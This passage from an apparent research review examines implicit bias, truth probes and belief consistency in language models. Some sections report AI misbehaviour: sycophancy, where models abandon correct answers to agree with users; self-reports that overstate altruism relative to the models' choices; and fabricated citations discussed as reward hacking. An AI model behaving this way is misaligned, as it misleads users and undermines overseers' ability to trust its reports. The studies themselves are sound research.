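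Hirsch and colleagues also had the models choose which of two fictional patients, one transgender and one cisgender, should get a medical appointment. They presented each pair once in each order. When asked directly, every model said that the two should be treated equally. Yet the OpenAI and Gemini models gave transgender patients more of the appointments for HIV tests and mental health, and most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology. This pattern looks more like separate links between groups and services than a general bias against transgender people, which should have appeared for every kind of appointment.

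Some of these choices could reflect guesses about who was more likely to need the appointment. To test this, Hirsch and colleagues gave both patients symptoms that a doctor had rated as equally urgent. The differences shrank but did not disappear.

### What happens when a model reasons first

Many recent models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to identify what a task is about. Apsel and Jones (2026) ran the word test with and without such reasoning in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. They used 15 stereotypes on which Bai and colleagues had found consistent bias, and repeated each test 50 times.

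| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result is the most informative, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two models, GPT-4.1 without reasoning and o3 with it, which may differ in other ways. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they told it to think step by step.

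Reasoning might weaken learned associations in general, or it might only let a model apply what it learned about prejudice. To tell these apart, Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words unrelated to social groups. "Cause" is a neutral word, but people often use it with bad things, as in "cause damage", while "restore" more often appears with good things, such as peace or health. The models tended to pair words like "cause" with bad terms and words like "restore" with good ones, and reasoning made no significant difference. This favours the second explanation, although the control was small, with only eight target words.

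Reasoning had the largest effect on the test linking race with guilt, and almost none on the tests that used "dark" and "light" for skin tone or "fat" and "thin" for weight. Apsel and Jones suggest that a test of prejudice is harder to recognise when its words have innocent everyday meanings, which fits what Sun and colleagues found. A lower score could also mean that the model had the same association but checked its answer before giving it. Apsel and Jones propose reading the models' written reasoning to see where the answers change.

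### Dialect and language as cues

Researchers can also leave the group out of the prompt. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect*, published in *Nature* in 2024, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave language models statements with the same meaning in Standard American English and in African American English. They had the models describe the speakers with adjectives. The models chose more negative adjectives for the speakers of African American English, although the prompt never mentioned race.

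Later studies examined other languages rather than repeating the original English experiment. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Bui and colleagues, who used Bai's word test to study German dialects. Models linked dialect speakers with words such as "uneducated" and "careless", and these associations affected simulated hiring decisions. The associations were stronger when the prompt named the dialect than when it only gave examples. Naming the dialect should have weakened them if the models had only failed to notice a sensitive subject. Perhaps training against prejudice covers race more thoroughly than regional speech.

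Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, compared naming a group with hinting at it. They gave eight models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a left–right economic scale and a libertarian–authoritarian social scale. Both scales run from −1 to 1, with right-wing and authoritarian views at the positive end. In one version they told the model, in English, to answer as a French-speaking person, and in another they gave it no role and presented the questionnaire in French.

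Gemini 2.0 Flash barely moved from its usual answers when given the French-speaking role, but it moved 0.24 to the right and 0.22 towards authoritarian views when given the questionnaire in French. GPT-4.1 mini moved in the same direction in both Czech versions, but further with the questionnaire (0.49 to the right, compared with 0.26 for the role). Llama 3.3 changed little in either version. Löhr and colleagues call the effect of the role an explicit stereotype and the effect of the questionnaire's language an implicit one.

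The second label is doubtful because a model that reads a question in Czech may draw on opinions it learned from Czech text without attributing them to Czech speakers as a group. Translation can also change a question's meaning. Multilingual annotators checked some of the translations, but critics have found that small changes in wording shift the answers to this questionnaire. Asking each question in several English paraphrases would show how much wording alone changes the answers. To test for a stereotype, researchers could keep the questionnaire in English and mention, for example, that the person answering it grew up in Prague.

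### Knowing a stereotype

A model could score highly on the word test simply because it has learned which associations people make. Anyone who has grown up around a stereotype can sort the list of home and office words to match it while thinking the stereotype false. Bai and colleagues do not want every model to score zero, because a model that did might be unable to detect stereotypes.

*Straattaal*, or "street language", is a Dutch way of speaking that developed in neighbourhoods with many migrants and borrows words from Sranan and Moroccan languages, among others. Oldenhof and colleagues asked seven models to pair lists of Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents with names such as Mohamed or Martijn. They also asked the models directly to rate each way of speaking on a scale from "without migration background" to "with migration background". Most of the models made the expected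 link between Straattaal and a migration background on both measures. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 0.87 on the word test and rated Straattaal 50 points closer to the migrant end of the scale than standard Dutch.

The two measures were also correlated across models and instructions, with a rank correlation of 0.58 when the word task left the language varieties and groups unnamed and 0.67 when it named them, although the paper later gives the second figure as 0.73. In 83 people who took a standard Implicit Association Test and the same rating task, the correlation was only 0.19. Oldenhof and colleagues conclude that different tasks may draw on the same learned associations in a model, which supports the single-state reading.

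The figures for people and models are less comparable than they look, because the figure for people describes differences between individuals, while the figures for models compare seven systems that vary widely in ability. A model that has learned more about Straattaal will probably score higher on both tasks, whatever kind of state produces its answers. Few developers would train a model to deny that Straattaal is connected to migration, since it arose from migration. The agreement between the measures therefore doesn't show what happens when training discourages the direct answer.

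Oldenhof and colleagues also gave the models' word test to 40 people. With no time pressure, the participants averaged 0.84, and in 100 of 160 tests they assigned every Straattaal word to the migrant name and every standard word to the other name. They had apparently noticed the two categories and sorted by them. If people sort the words deliberately, a high score is not in itself evidence of an automatic attitude, in a person or a model.

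*Could you be wrong* (2025) describes an exchange that also suggests deliberate use of a stereotype. Its author gave ChatGPT one of Bai's word lists and then asked, "could you be wrong?" The reply suggested that ChatGPT had taken the list as a request for stereotypical answers. This is only one exchange, and the model might have made up the explanation afterwards. When Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 check its own responses for bias, it mostly found none.

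Researchers could test this interpretation by varying the instructions. They could tell a model to sort the words according to the common stereotype, then to sort them fairly, and compare both results with the result when it is told only to sort them. If the plain instruction gave the same result as the stereotype instruction, and the fair one gave a score near zero, the model would probably be reporting a stereotype that it can also set aside. To see whether the stereotype still affects what the model does, they would need to test the model on decisions where the stereotype provides no useful information, such as choosing between patients with equally urgent symptoms.

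### Forced choices

The word test also forces the model to pick a name for every word. This alone can't create a stereotyped pattern, because a model that picked at random would score about zero. But if researchers always take the most probable answer, a model that gives the stereotyped name a probability of only 0.55 for every word will score a perfect 1. If they sampled answers at a temperature of 1, the same model would score about 0.1 on average.

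Sun and colleagues always took the most probable answer, so their 91.4% measures how often the model favoured the stereotype, not how strongly. The answer probabilities would show the strength. Another control is to let the model answer "either", which would show whether it still expresses a preference when it isn't forced to choose. Adding such an option can change the result completely. In a pilot for a study of altruism, Sandro Andric offered models a selfish option, a generous one and a balanced one, and every model chose the balanced option every time.

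### Associations, self-reports and choices about altruism

For the main study, Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, removed the balanced option. He tested 24 models from nine companies in three ways:

- *Association.* The models sorted 32 words, such as "generous" and "greedy", into "self-interest" or "other-interest". The score was the share of positive words that a model put under other-interest plus the share of negative words it put under self-interest, minus 1.
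- *Choice.* They advised a friend in 17 situations, such as whether to spend a free Saturday relaxing or helping a neighbour move. Each model saw every situation three times and could answer only A or B.
- *Self-report.* They rated themselves from 1 to 7 on 15 statements about altruism, some of them worded in reverse to catch models that agree with everything.

The average association score was 0.87. The models recommended the generous option 65.6% of the time, ranging from 48% for Mistral Nemo to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their average self-rating was 5.65 out of 7, which Andric converted to 77.5% by treating 1 as 0% and 7 as 100%.

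Models with stronger associations were not reliably more generous (*r* = .22, *p* = .29). Self-reports did not clearly predict choices either (*r* = .36, *p* = .08). Andric compared each model's self-rating with its choices and concluded that 18 of the 24 models overestimated their altruism by more than five percentage points. Grok 4 Fast had the largest gap, with a self-rating of 89% but generous choices 56% of the time. Only Llama 3.1 8B clearly underestimated its altruism.

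Andric suggests that training may reward models for expressing generous values but not for acting on them. His study is valuable because it takes all three measures from the same models, but it does not establish that associations are unrelated to behaviour. With 24 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.19 to .57. The correlation in his eight-model pilot was −.63, which shows how unstable such figures are in small samples.

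The association test was also very easy. The positive words included "altruistic" and "selfless", and the negative ones "selfish" and "self-serving", so a model could sort them knowing little more than their definitions. Ten of the 24 models scored above 0.9, and when nearly all models do well on a test, their scores can't predict much about how they differ. Andric acknowledges that the test measures the meanings of words rather than unconscious attitudes. A better test would use words that don't already mean generous or selfish.

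His choice task measured the models' advice rather than their own conduct. In one situation, the choice was whether to swim out to a drowning stranger or wait for help, and someone who would take that risk might still tell a friend not to.

The claim that 75% of models overestimated themselves has a more basic problem, because the two percentages measure different things. A rating of 5.65 out of 7 on statements about altruism isn't a prediction that the model will recommend the generous option in 77.5% of these situations. A model could describe itself accurately and still show a gap because the situations were hard. Andric recommends that future evaluations ask models to predict their own behaviour. If each model first estimated how often it would give the generous advice in these 17 situations, researchers could compare the estimate with its choices on the same scale.

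## Probes of internal activations compared with the model's answers

Factual questions avoid the mismatch of scales in Andric's study, because researchers can check a model's answer and a probe's output against the same correct answer. The two sometimes disagree, and these cases are the main evidence for the hidden-knowledge claim. For example, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that, when asked whether Sting is a police officer, gave "yes" a high probability, while a probe on its activations indicated "no".

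### How researchers train a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual procedure for fitting a linear probe to true and false sentences. They record the activation at each sentence's final full stop, which can carry information from the whole sentence, and subtract the average activation so that only the differences between sentences remain. They fit a separate probe at every layer and call its weight vector the *truth direction*.

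Each probe's score is its *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true sentence above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A probe that scores close to 0 also separates true sentences from false ones, but it ranks the false ones higher.

Liu and colleagues determined the model's answer by giving it a question and comparing the probabilities of "true" and "false" as the next word. Comparing this answer with the probe's output slightly favours the probe, which is trained on many labelled examples, while the model is given none.

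### Three early methods

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network, or probe, to tell true statements from false ones. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes how they trained it on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising facts about one topic. But *Truth is Universal* (2024) points out that all their training sentences were affirmative. This may be why the probe failed when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences with "not".

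Labels are a problem if people don't know the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore developed a method that needs none, called Contrast-Consistent Search. They took a question such as "Are cats mammals?", wrote one version that ended in "yes" and another that ended in "no", and recorded the activations for both. They subtracted the average "yes" activation from the first and the average "no" activation from the second, to remove the effect of the words themselves. Then they fitted a probe that gives each version a probability of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻, by minimising the average over all questions of

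$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second prevents the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, compared with 0.25 if it gives 0.5 to both.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, this method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also added questions with wrong answers to the start of the prompt. In one model, UnifiedQA, this cut the accuracy of the model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

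However, the formula doesn't refer to truth, so any feature that belongs to exactly one of the two versions would give a low loss, including "most people would say this". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the hidden assumption that once the difference between "yes" and "no" is removed, the most prominent remaining difference is the knowledge researchers want. Burns and colleagues' method also can't tell which end of its scale means "true", so they used whichever labelling was more accurate.

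Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied the method to stereotypes. They tested 16 models on sentences such as "Women are too emotional to lead", each paired with a harmless alternative. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". This lowered the scores of the models that had separated harmful from harmless sentences well, so the probes for those models were sensitive to negation. But the probes may have separated the sentences by offensiveness rather than truth, so they can't establish that a model internally represents a stereotype as false.

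In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark returned to using labeled data, but with linear probes, which can do very little computation of their own. According to Poulis and colleagues, Marks and Tegmark chose activations that they had already found to influence the model's output, and their truth directions carried over to new topics and sentence structures.

### Why probes and answers disagree

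Azaria and Mitchell's title suggests that a model lies when its output contradicts its internals. Liu and colleagues tested this idea by comparing how confident the probe and the model were on each question. They sorted the disagreements into three classes:

- *Confabulation*: the model confidently gives a wrong answer, and the probe is unsure.
- *Deception*: the model is confidently wrong, and the probe is confidently right. Liu and colleagues took this word from earlier papers and do not claim that the model intends to mislead anyone.
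- *Heterogeneity*: the probe does better on some groups of questions and the model's answers on others.

The experiments used two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and three datasets: general yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ), and true and false statements written by volunteers and paid workers online (CREAK). The results reported here are for GPT-J.

| Questions | Model's answer | Probe | Weighted average of the two |
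|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

CREAK produced many cases of "deception", in which the probe and the model confidently gave conflicting answers, but the other two datasets produced few. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probe's advantage to better *calibration*, meaning that answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. The model was often overconfident. A probe that gives 55% to the right answer counts as correct, but this is weak evidence that the model internally represented the right answer but didn't give it.

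The weighted average did best on all three sets, so the model's answers contained some information the probe missed. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL itself on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Some of the probe's advantage over the original model may therefore have come from the labelled examples used to train the probe. The "deception" in CREAK is also doubtful, because the model's answers there were no better than guessing and Liu and colleagues suspect a better prompt would have changed them.

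### Measuring hidden knowledge by ranking answers

A model can know a fact and still give a wrong answer because of the way its answer was sampled. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, avoid relying on one answer by defining knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. If *A* is the set of correct answers to a question, *W* a set of plausible wrong ones, and *S* any method of scoring answers, the model's knowledge of that question is

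$$K = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(a) > S(w)\right]$$

where the last symbol counts 1 if the correct answer scores higher and 0 if it doesn't. *K* is therefore the share of correct–wrong pairs in the right order. External knowledge uses scores from the model's output probabilities, and internal knowledge uses scores from its activations. A model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal score gives a clearly higher average *K* than every external score.

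Suppose Ruth Calder wrote a novel, and a model and a probe each score five answers to the question of who wrote it. The names and numbers are invented.

| Answer | Correct? | Output probability | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth Calder | Yes | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| R. Calder | Yes | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| Paul Weir | No | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Joan Hobbs | No | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Peter Nash | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |

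Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the three wrong ones gives six pairs. By output probability, "Paul Weir" ranks first, so the model would most likely give that wrong answer. "Ruth Calder" ranks above only Hobbs and Nash, and "R. Calder" ranks above only Nash, so *K* is 3/6, or 0.5. By the probe's scores, the only pair in the wrong order is "R. Calder" and Weir, so *K* is 5/6, or about 0.83. The relative gap is (5/6 − 3/6)/(3/6), or about 67%.

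Gekhman and colleagues asked three models about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct one if it was missing, and had another language model grade them. They used three external scores, two based on the probability of producing an answer and one on the probability that the model would say "True" when asked if the answer was correct. The internal score came from a linear probe trained on other questions, most of which the model could answer.

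The probe gave a higher *K* than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. Asking the model to check an answer always worked better than measuring how likely it was to produce that answer.

Gemma's response to "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" shows how the scores can differ. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine of the same name. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. When asked to check answers, it scored both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" 0.98. Only the probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all the wrong ones.

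Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts, and there were other cases like it. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The share fell to 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues counted only questions where no correct answer had appeared in any wording and the standard answer had a probability below 0.01. Some of these cases will be luck, since even a random ranking sometimes puts the right answer first.

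The probe in this study reads the model's activations after the model has read the proposed answer, so it shows that the model can recognise the answer, not that the answer was in its activations while it was writing "BMW". Gekhman and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. People who can't recall an actor's name can often pick it out of a list, which doesn't mean they have two conflicting beliefs about who the actor is. The result fits the cue-bound claim better than the two-state reading, because the model has the information but can use it only when given the right cue.

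The measure also does not test whether the model can use the fact in an inference. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that knowing Paris is the capital of France may require knowing that Paris is in France, which *K* does not test.

### When the model's threshold is in the wrong place

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from given premises. It did in half the cases, and in the other half they had changed one detail so that it did not. The model answered "YES" every time, but a probe on its activations distinguished the two kinds of case with an AUC of 0.96, even on forms of argument the probe had not seen in training.

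Villuri and colleagues then looked at the score *z* that the model gives each possible next token. If it has to choose between two answers, it says "YES" whenever the *margin*

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

is above zero. Valid conclusions tended to have higher margins than invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.89, but all the margins were positive. A model that gives valid conclusions a margin of about 4 and invalid ones about 2 says "YES" to both, although it has told them apart. When the researchers moved the threshold from 0 to about 2.9, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect.

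The probe added only 0.076 to the AUC, so most of the information was already in the model's output scores. This supports the single-state reading, in which one state produced both the probe's success and the model's useless answers. Training the model to please people did not cause the misplaced threshold, since the version with only pretraining already had it.

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier studies call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores, but this is too strong for the factual questions in *Inside-Out*. A threshold can explain why a model answers "YES" to everything, but moving it can't change how the model ranks the answers to a question, such as Gemma's ranking of BMW above Volvo. *K* depends only on that ranking. The probe in *Inside-Out* also outperformed the model's "True" scores, which are closely related to the margin.

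### What else a probe might detect

A probe can use anything that distinguishes the true sentences from the false ones in its training data. Villuri and colleagues checked for this by removing the premises, which left no way to tell whether the conclusion followed. The probe's AUC fell only from 0.96 to 0.82, so much of its success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded. Plausibility helped much less when the false conclusions used the same words as the true ones with the roles swapped. The AUC was then 0.92 with the premises and 0.59 without them.

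The problem is worse when models write their own answers. In another test, Villuri and colleagues had models write the conclusions, then used ten visible features, such as length and format, to predict which ones were correct. For the 4B model, these predictions had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe, because the model's bad answers were often just fragments. A probe that predicts errors in this setting may detect only that an answer looks unfinished.

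A probe could also track what a user expects to hear instead of what is true. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) separated the two by telling Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement would go against expectations. They labeled true statements as "lies" in this test, so a probe for literal truth should score close to 0 and a probe for the user's expectations should score close to 1. Probes trained on ordinary facts scored about 0.55, so they did not track either one cleanly.

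Ying and colleagues found a similar failure with *sycophancy*, where a model changes its answer to agree with the user. They asked models science questions, then repeated them after the user claimed expertise and suggested an answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths did little better than chance at detecting when a model had abandoned its original answer. They worked better on versions of the models with only pretraining (AUC 0.74) than on the 70B and 8B assistant versions (0.62 and 0.59). Assistant training apparently changed how the models represent such answers. It is unclear whether the assistant still represents its original answer as true while it agrees with the user.

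Negation causes probe errors mainly in the early layers. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested it on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe got almost every comparison backwards, but it worked well in the middle layers. Truth directions for arithmetic and for counting over longer lists of cities appeared later in the network than those for simple facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes handled negation on none of six topics in Llama 2 7B but on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, though it counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard.

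Several other studies find that probes transfer poorly to new material. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested them on altered versions of familiar statements and concluded that representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a probe trained on about 4,000 true and false statements could not detect citations a model had made up, but a probe trained on citations scored 0.895 on the hardest ones. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) shows that the prompt can also matter for probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

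These failures don't prove that a model lacks a general representation of truth. When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their kinds of statement, including the sycophantic answers, it did well on all of them. They conclude that models contain some directions that separate true from false statements on almost every subject and others that do so on only one, and that a probe trained on a single subject finds a mixture of the two. Still, researchers can't assume that a probe will work on material unlike its training data, such as a false claim they have trained a model to accept.

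### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A model may represent truth accurately without using that representation, which Herrmann and Levinstein's condition requires. Ying and colleagues tested for such use in Llama 3.1 8B by changing its activations along truth directions as it processed about 1,000 factual questions. For each question, they compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Changes along directions specific to one subject improved the odds of the correct answer by about 5% on average, while changes along the general truth direction made them about 7% worse. The changes had almost no effect on questions where the model already favoured the wrong answer.

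The model may therefore not use the direction that best detects truth across subjects when it answers. Ying and colleagues suggest that this direction could be a blend of narrower ones, only some of which affect the output. The small effect where the model was already wrong also makes it doubtful that the model had encoded the correct answer and needed only a slight change to its activations to give it.

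If an intervention like this alters the answer, it shows that the direction can affect the model, but the artificial change may be larger than any that occurs in normal use, or may disturb something else. Comparing it with a random change of the same size would help to rule this out. An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in several places. Ying and colleagues found five directions at right angles to one another that each separated true from false statements across all their subjects, so removing one would leave four others.

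Researchers could instead remove as much of the information as possible and test whether the model's answers get worse. Ying and colleagues removed the information about one kind of truth at a time, but they measured the effect on other probes rather than on the model's answers.

### Larger models and models that reason

Villuri and colleagues found that the probe's advantage over the margin almost disappeared as models grew, falling from 0.076 in the 0.6B model to 0.010 at 4B and 0.008 at 8B. But the 8B model answered correctly less often than the 4B model (84.8% compared with 93.2%) because it often wrote something other than "YES" or "NO".

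Reasoning at length before answering also raised the 0.6B model's accuracy, to 90.2%, about the same as the 89.8% a probe achieved on the model's activations without reasoning. Moving the threshold raised accuracy only to 81%, so the reasoning probably did more than correct the threshold.

Reasoning can also help models recall simple facts that need no working out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on and off. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted how often at least one was right. Reasoning raised this figure for every model, in some cases almost doubling it, and the weaker models gained more. With reasoning on, the models gave correct answers that they rarely or never gave with it off.

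Part of the gain came from more computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the repeated sentence "Let me think.", its accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Related facts helped more. The researchers collected the facts the model had mentioned while reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off, which recovered most of the improvement. Learned associations may therefore help a model state a correct answer that it would otherwise miss. They can also mislead it, since reasoning that contained invented facts more often ended in a wrong answer.

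## Consistency across differently worded questions and decisions

Information that a model can recall only when given the right cue may not amount to a belief. Someone who believes that a shop closes at five will say so when asked, hurry at half past four, and refuse to bet that the shop is open at six. A mere association between the shop and "five" might produce only the spoken answer. A belief should therefore show in every task that bears on it, unless the believer has a reason to hide it. Researchers can test for this difference without examining a model's internals, by asking about the same thing in many ways.

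### The reversal curse

One way to change the cue is to reverse the question. For *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts about fictitious celebrities. The name always came first in 30 of the facts, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description always came first in another 30, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The training data included 30 paraphrases of each fact. The researchers then asked about the facts in both directions, using new wordings.

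| Order in training | Correct when the question kept that order | Correct when the question reversed it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is partly low because a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Given a description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set, so unlucky sampling does not explain the zeros. Larger models, more training data and a different model family (Llama) made no difference. Neither did adding facts stated in both orders, from which a model might have learned that such sentences can be reversed.

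The models easily inferred "B is A" when "A is B" was in the prompt. They failed only when they had to retrieve the fact from their weights.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern for real people. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it correctly named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could identify Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because the researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training data, and OpenAI may have trained it not to discuss private individuals. However, Llama models without assistant training showed the same asymmetry.

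Direction matters because of how the training loss is defined. For a sentence that starts with Barrington's name, the loss includes the probability of the film given the name, but not the probability of the name given the film. Training therefore adjusts the weights to make the film more likely after "Barrington". Storing her name with the film as well would not lower the loss on that sentence. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified network. Training on one direction leaves the weights for the reverse link at exactly zero, so the network gives the possible answers equal probability.

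Models trained in other ways do better on reversed questions. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversed task, while Llama scored 0%. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, study models that learn to restore hidden words anywhere in a text. They show that when such a model learns a fact in one direction, it also strengthens links it can reuse to answer the reverse question. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, kept the ordinary training objective but trained on every text twice, once with the word order reversed and the names left intact, which also helped. They think that without such a change even the whole internet would not be enough training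 data, because most facts appear in it only rarely and may never appear in the other order.

A model that answers questions about a fact in both directions may have two associations rather than one belief that covers both. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, compared several training methods that reduce the reversal curse. Models answered reverse questions correctly only if training had at some point made them predict the name itself. Their activations showed little sign of a single representation of each fact, and looked more like two entries, one for each direction.

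### Recalling an answer and recognising it

Newer models still show a milder form of the asymmetry. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of facts when asked in the usual direction and 74% in reverse. The gap disappeared when models only had to verify an answer. On that task, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. The paper concludes that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

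That conclusion may be too generous. The question "Is Tom Cruise the son of Mary Lee Pfeiffer?" contains Cruise's name, the cue that already worked. A model could answer by recalling Cruise's mother and comparing the names, without any link from Pfeiffer to Cruise. Letting the models reason before answering also narrowed the gap in recall, perhaps because a model can then think of likely actors and recall each one's mother. In both cases, the model has the information and can use it when the right name appears, as the cue-bound claim predicts.

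### Predicting decisions from one degree of belief

A reversed question tests only one pair of cues. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, examined whether a model's answers to many different prompts are consistent with each other. They took an interpretationist approach, reasoning that if a model acts on a degree of belief, one number per case should be enough to predict its answers.

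They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three domains with 500 cases each:

- *Kidney disease.* The model read a patient's age, blood pressure history and similar details, and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
- *Werewolf.* It read the transcript of a party game in which some players have secret roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf.
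- *Social science.* It read about two versions of a survey experiment and judged which would produce the higher average result.

Each case came with 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a verbal scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or as a choice among ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no standard for deciding. The rest set a standard through a minimum probability, the relative severity of the two possible mistakes, or a bet. For example, if missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, the right policy is to screen whenever the probability of disease is at least 20%. The same threshold applies to a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise. In both cases, a ratio of *r* to 1 corresponds to a threshold of 1/(*r* +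 1).

Smolin and Wilder assumed that the model has a degree of belief *z<sub>i</sub>* about case *i*, somewhere between 0 and 1, and that its chance of answering "yes" to decision *j* follows

$$\log\frac{\Pr(a_{ij}=1)}{1-\Pr(a_{ij}=1)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z_i}{1-z_i}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Here *a<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Both sides use the logarithm of the odds, which converts a probability to a scale with no upper or lower limit. Since β<sub>j</sub> is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. β<sub>j</sub> determines how sharply the model switches from "no" to "yes", and α<sub>j</sub> and β<sub>j</sub> together determine the switch point, which is the belief at which the two answers are equally likely. If the switch point is *z* = 0.2 and β<sub>j</sub> is 3, the model will screen about 83% of patients when its belief is 0.3 and 8% when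 it is 0.1. If β<sub>j</sub> is 1, the figures are 63% and 31%, so the belief predicts the model's decision much less well. The number that a model gives when asked for a probability also varies at random, but its average is *z<sub>i</sub>*, so *z* is on the same scale as stated probabilities.

The researchers estimated α<sub>j</sub> and β<sub>j</sub> on some of the cases. On new cases, they inferred *z<sub>i</sub>* from the three likelihood judgements alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also inferred it from the decisions alone and used it to predict the likelihood judgements. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, which measures ranking as AUC does but also works for answers on a scale. Concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 for the most capable models, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower.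 For the best models, the researchers could leave out one way of setting the standard, or a whole domain, when fitting the equation and still predict those decisions well.

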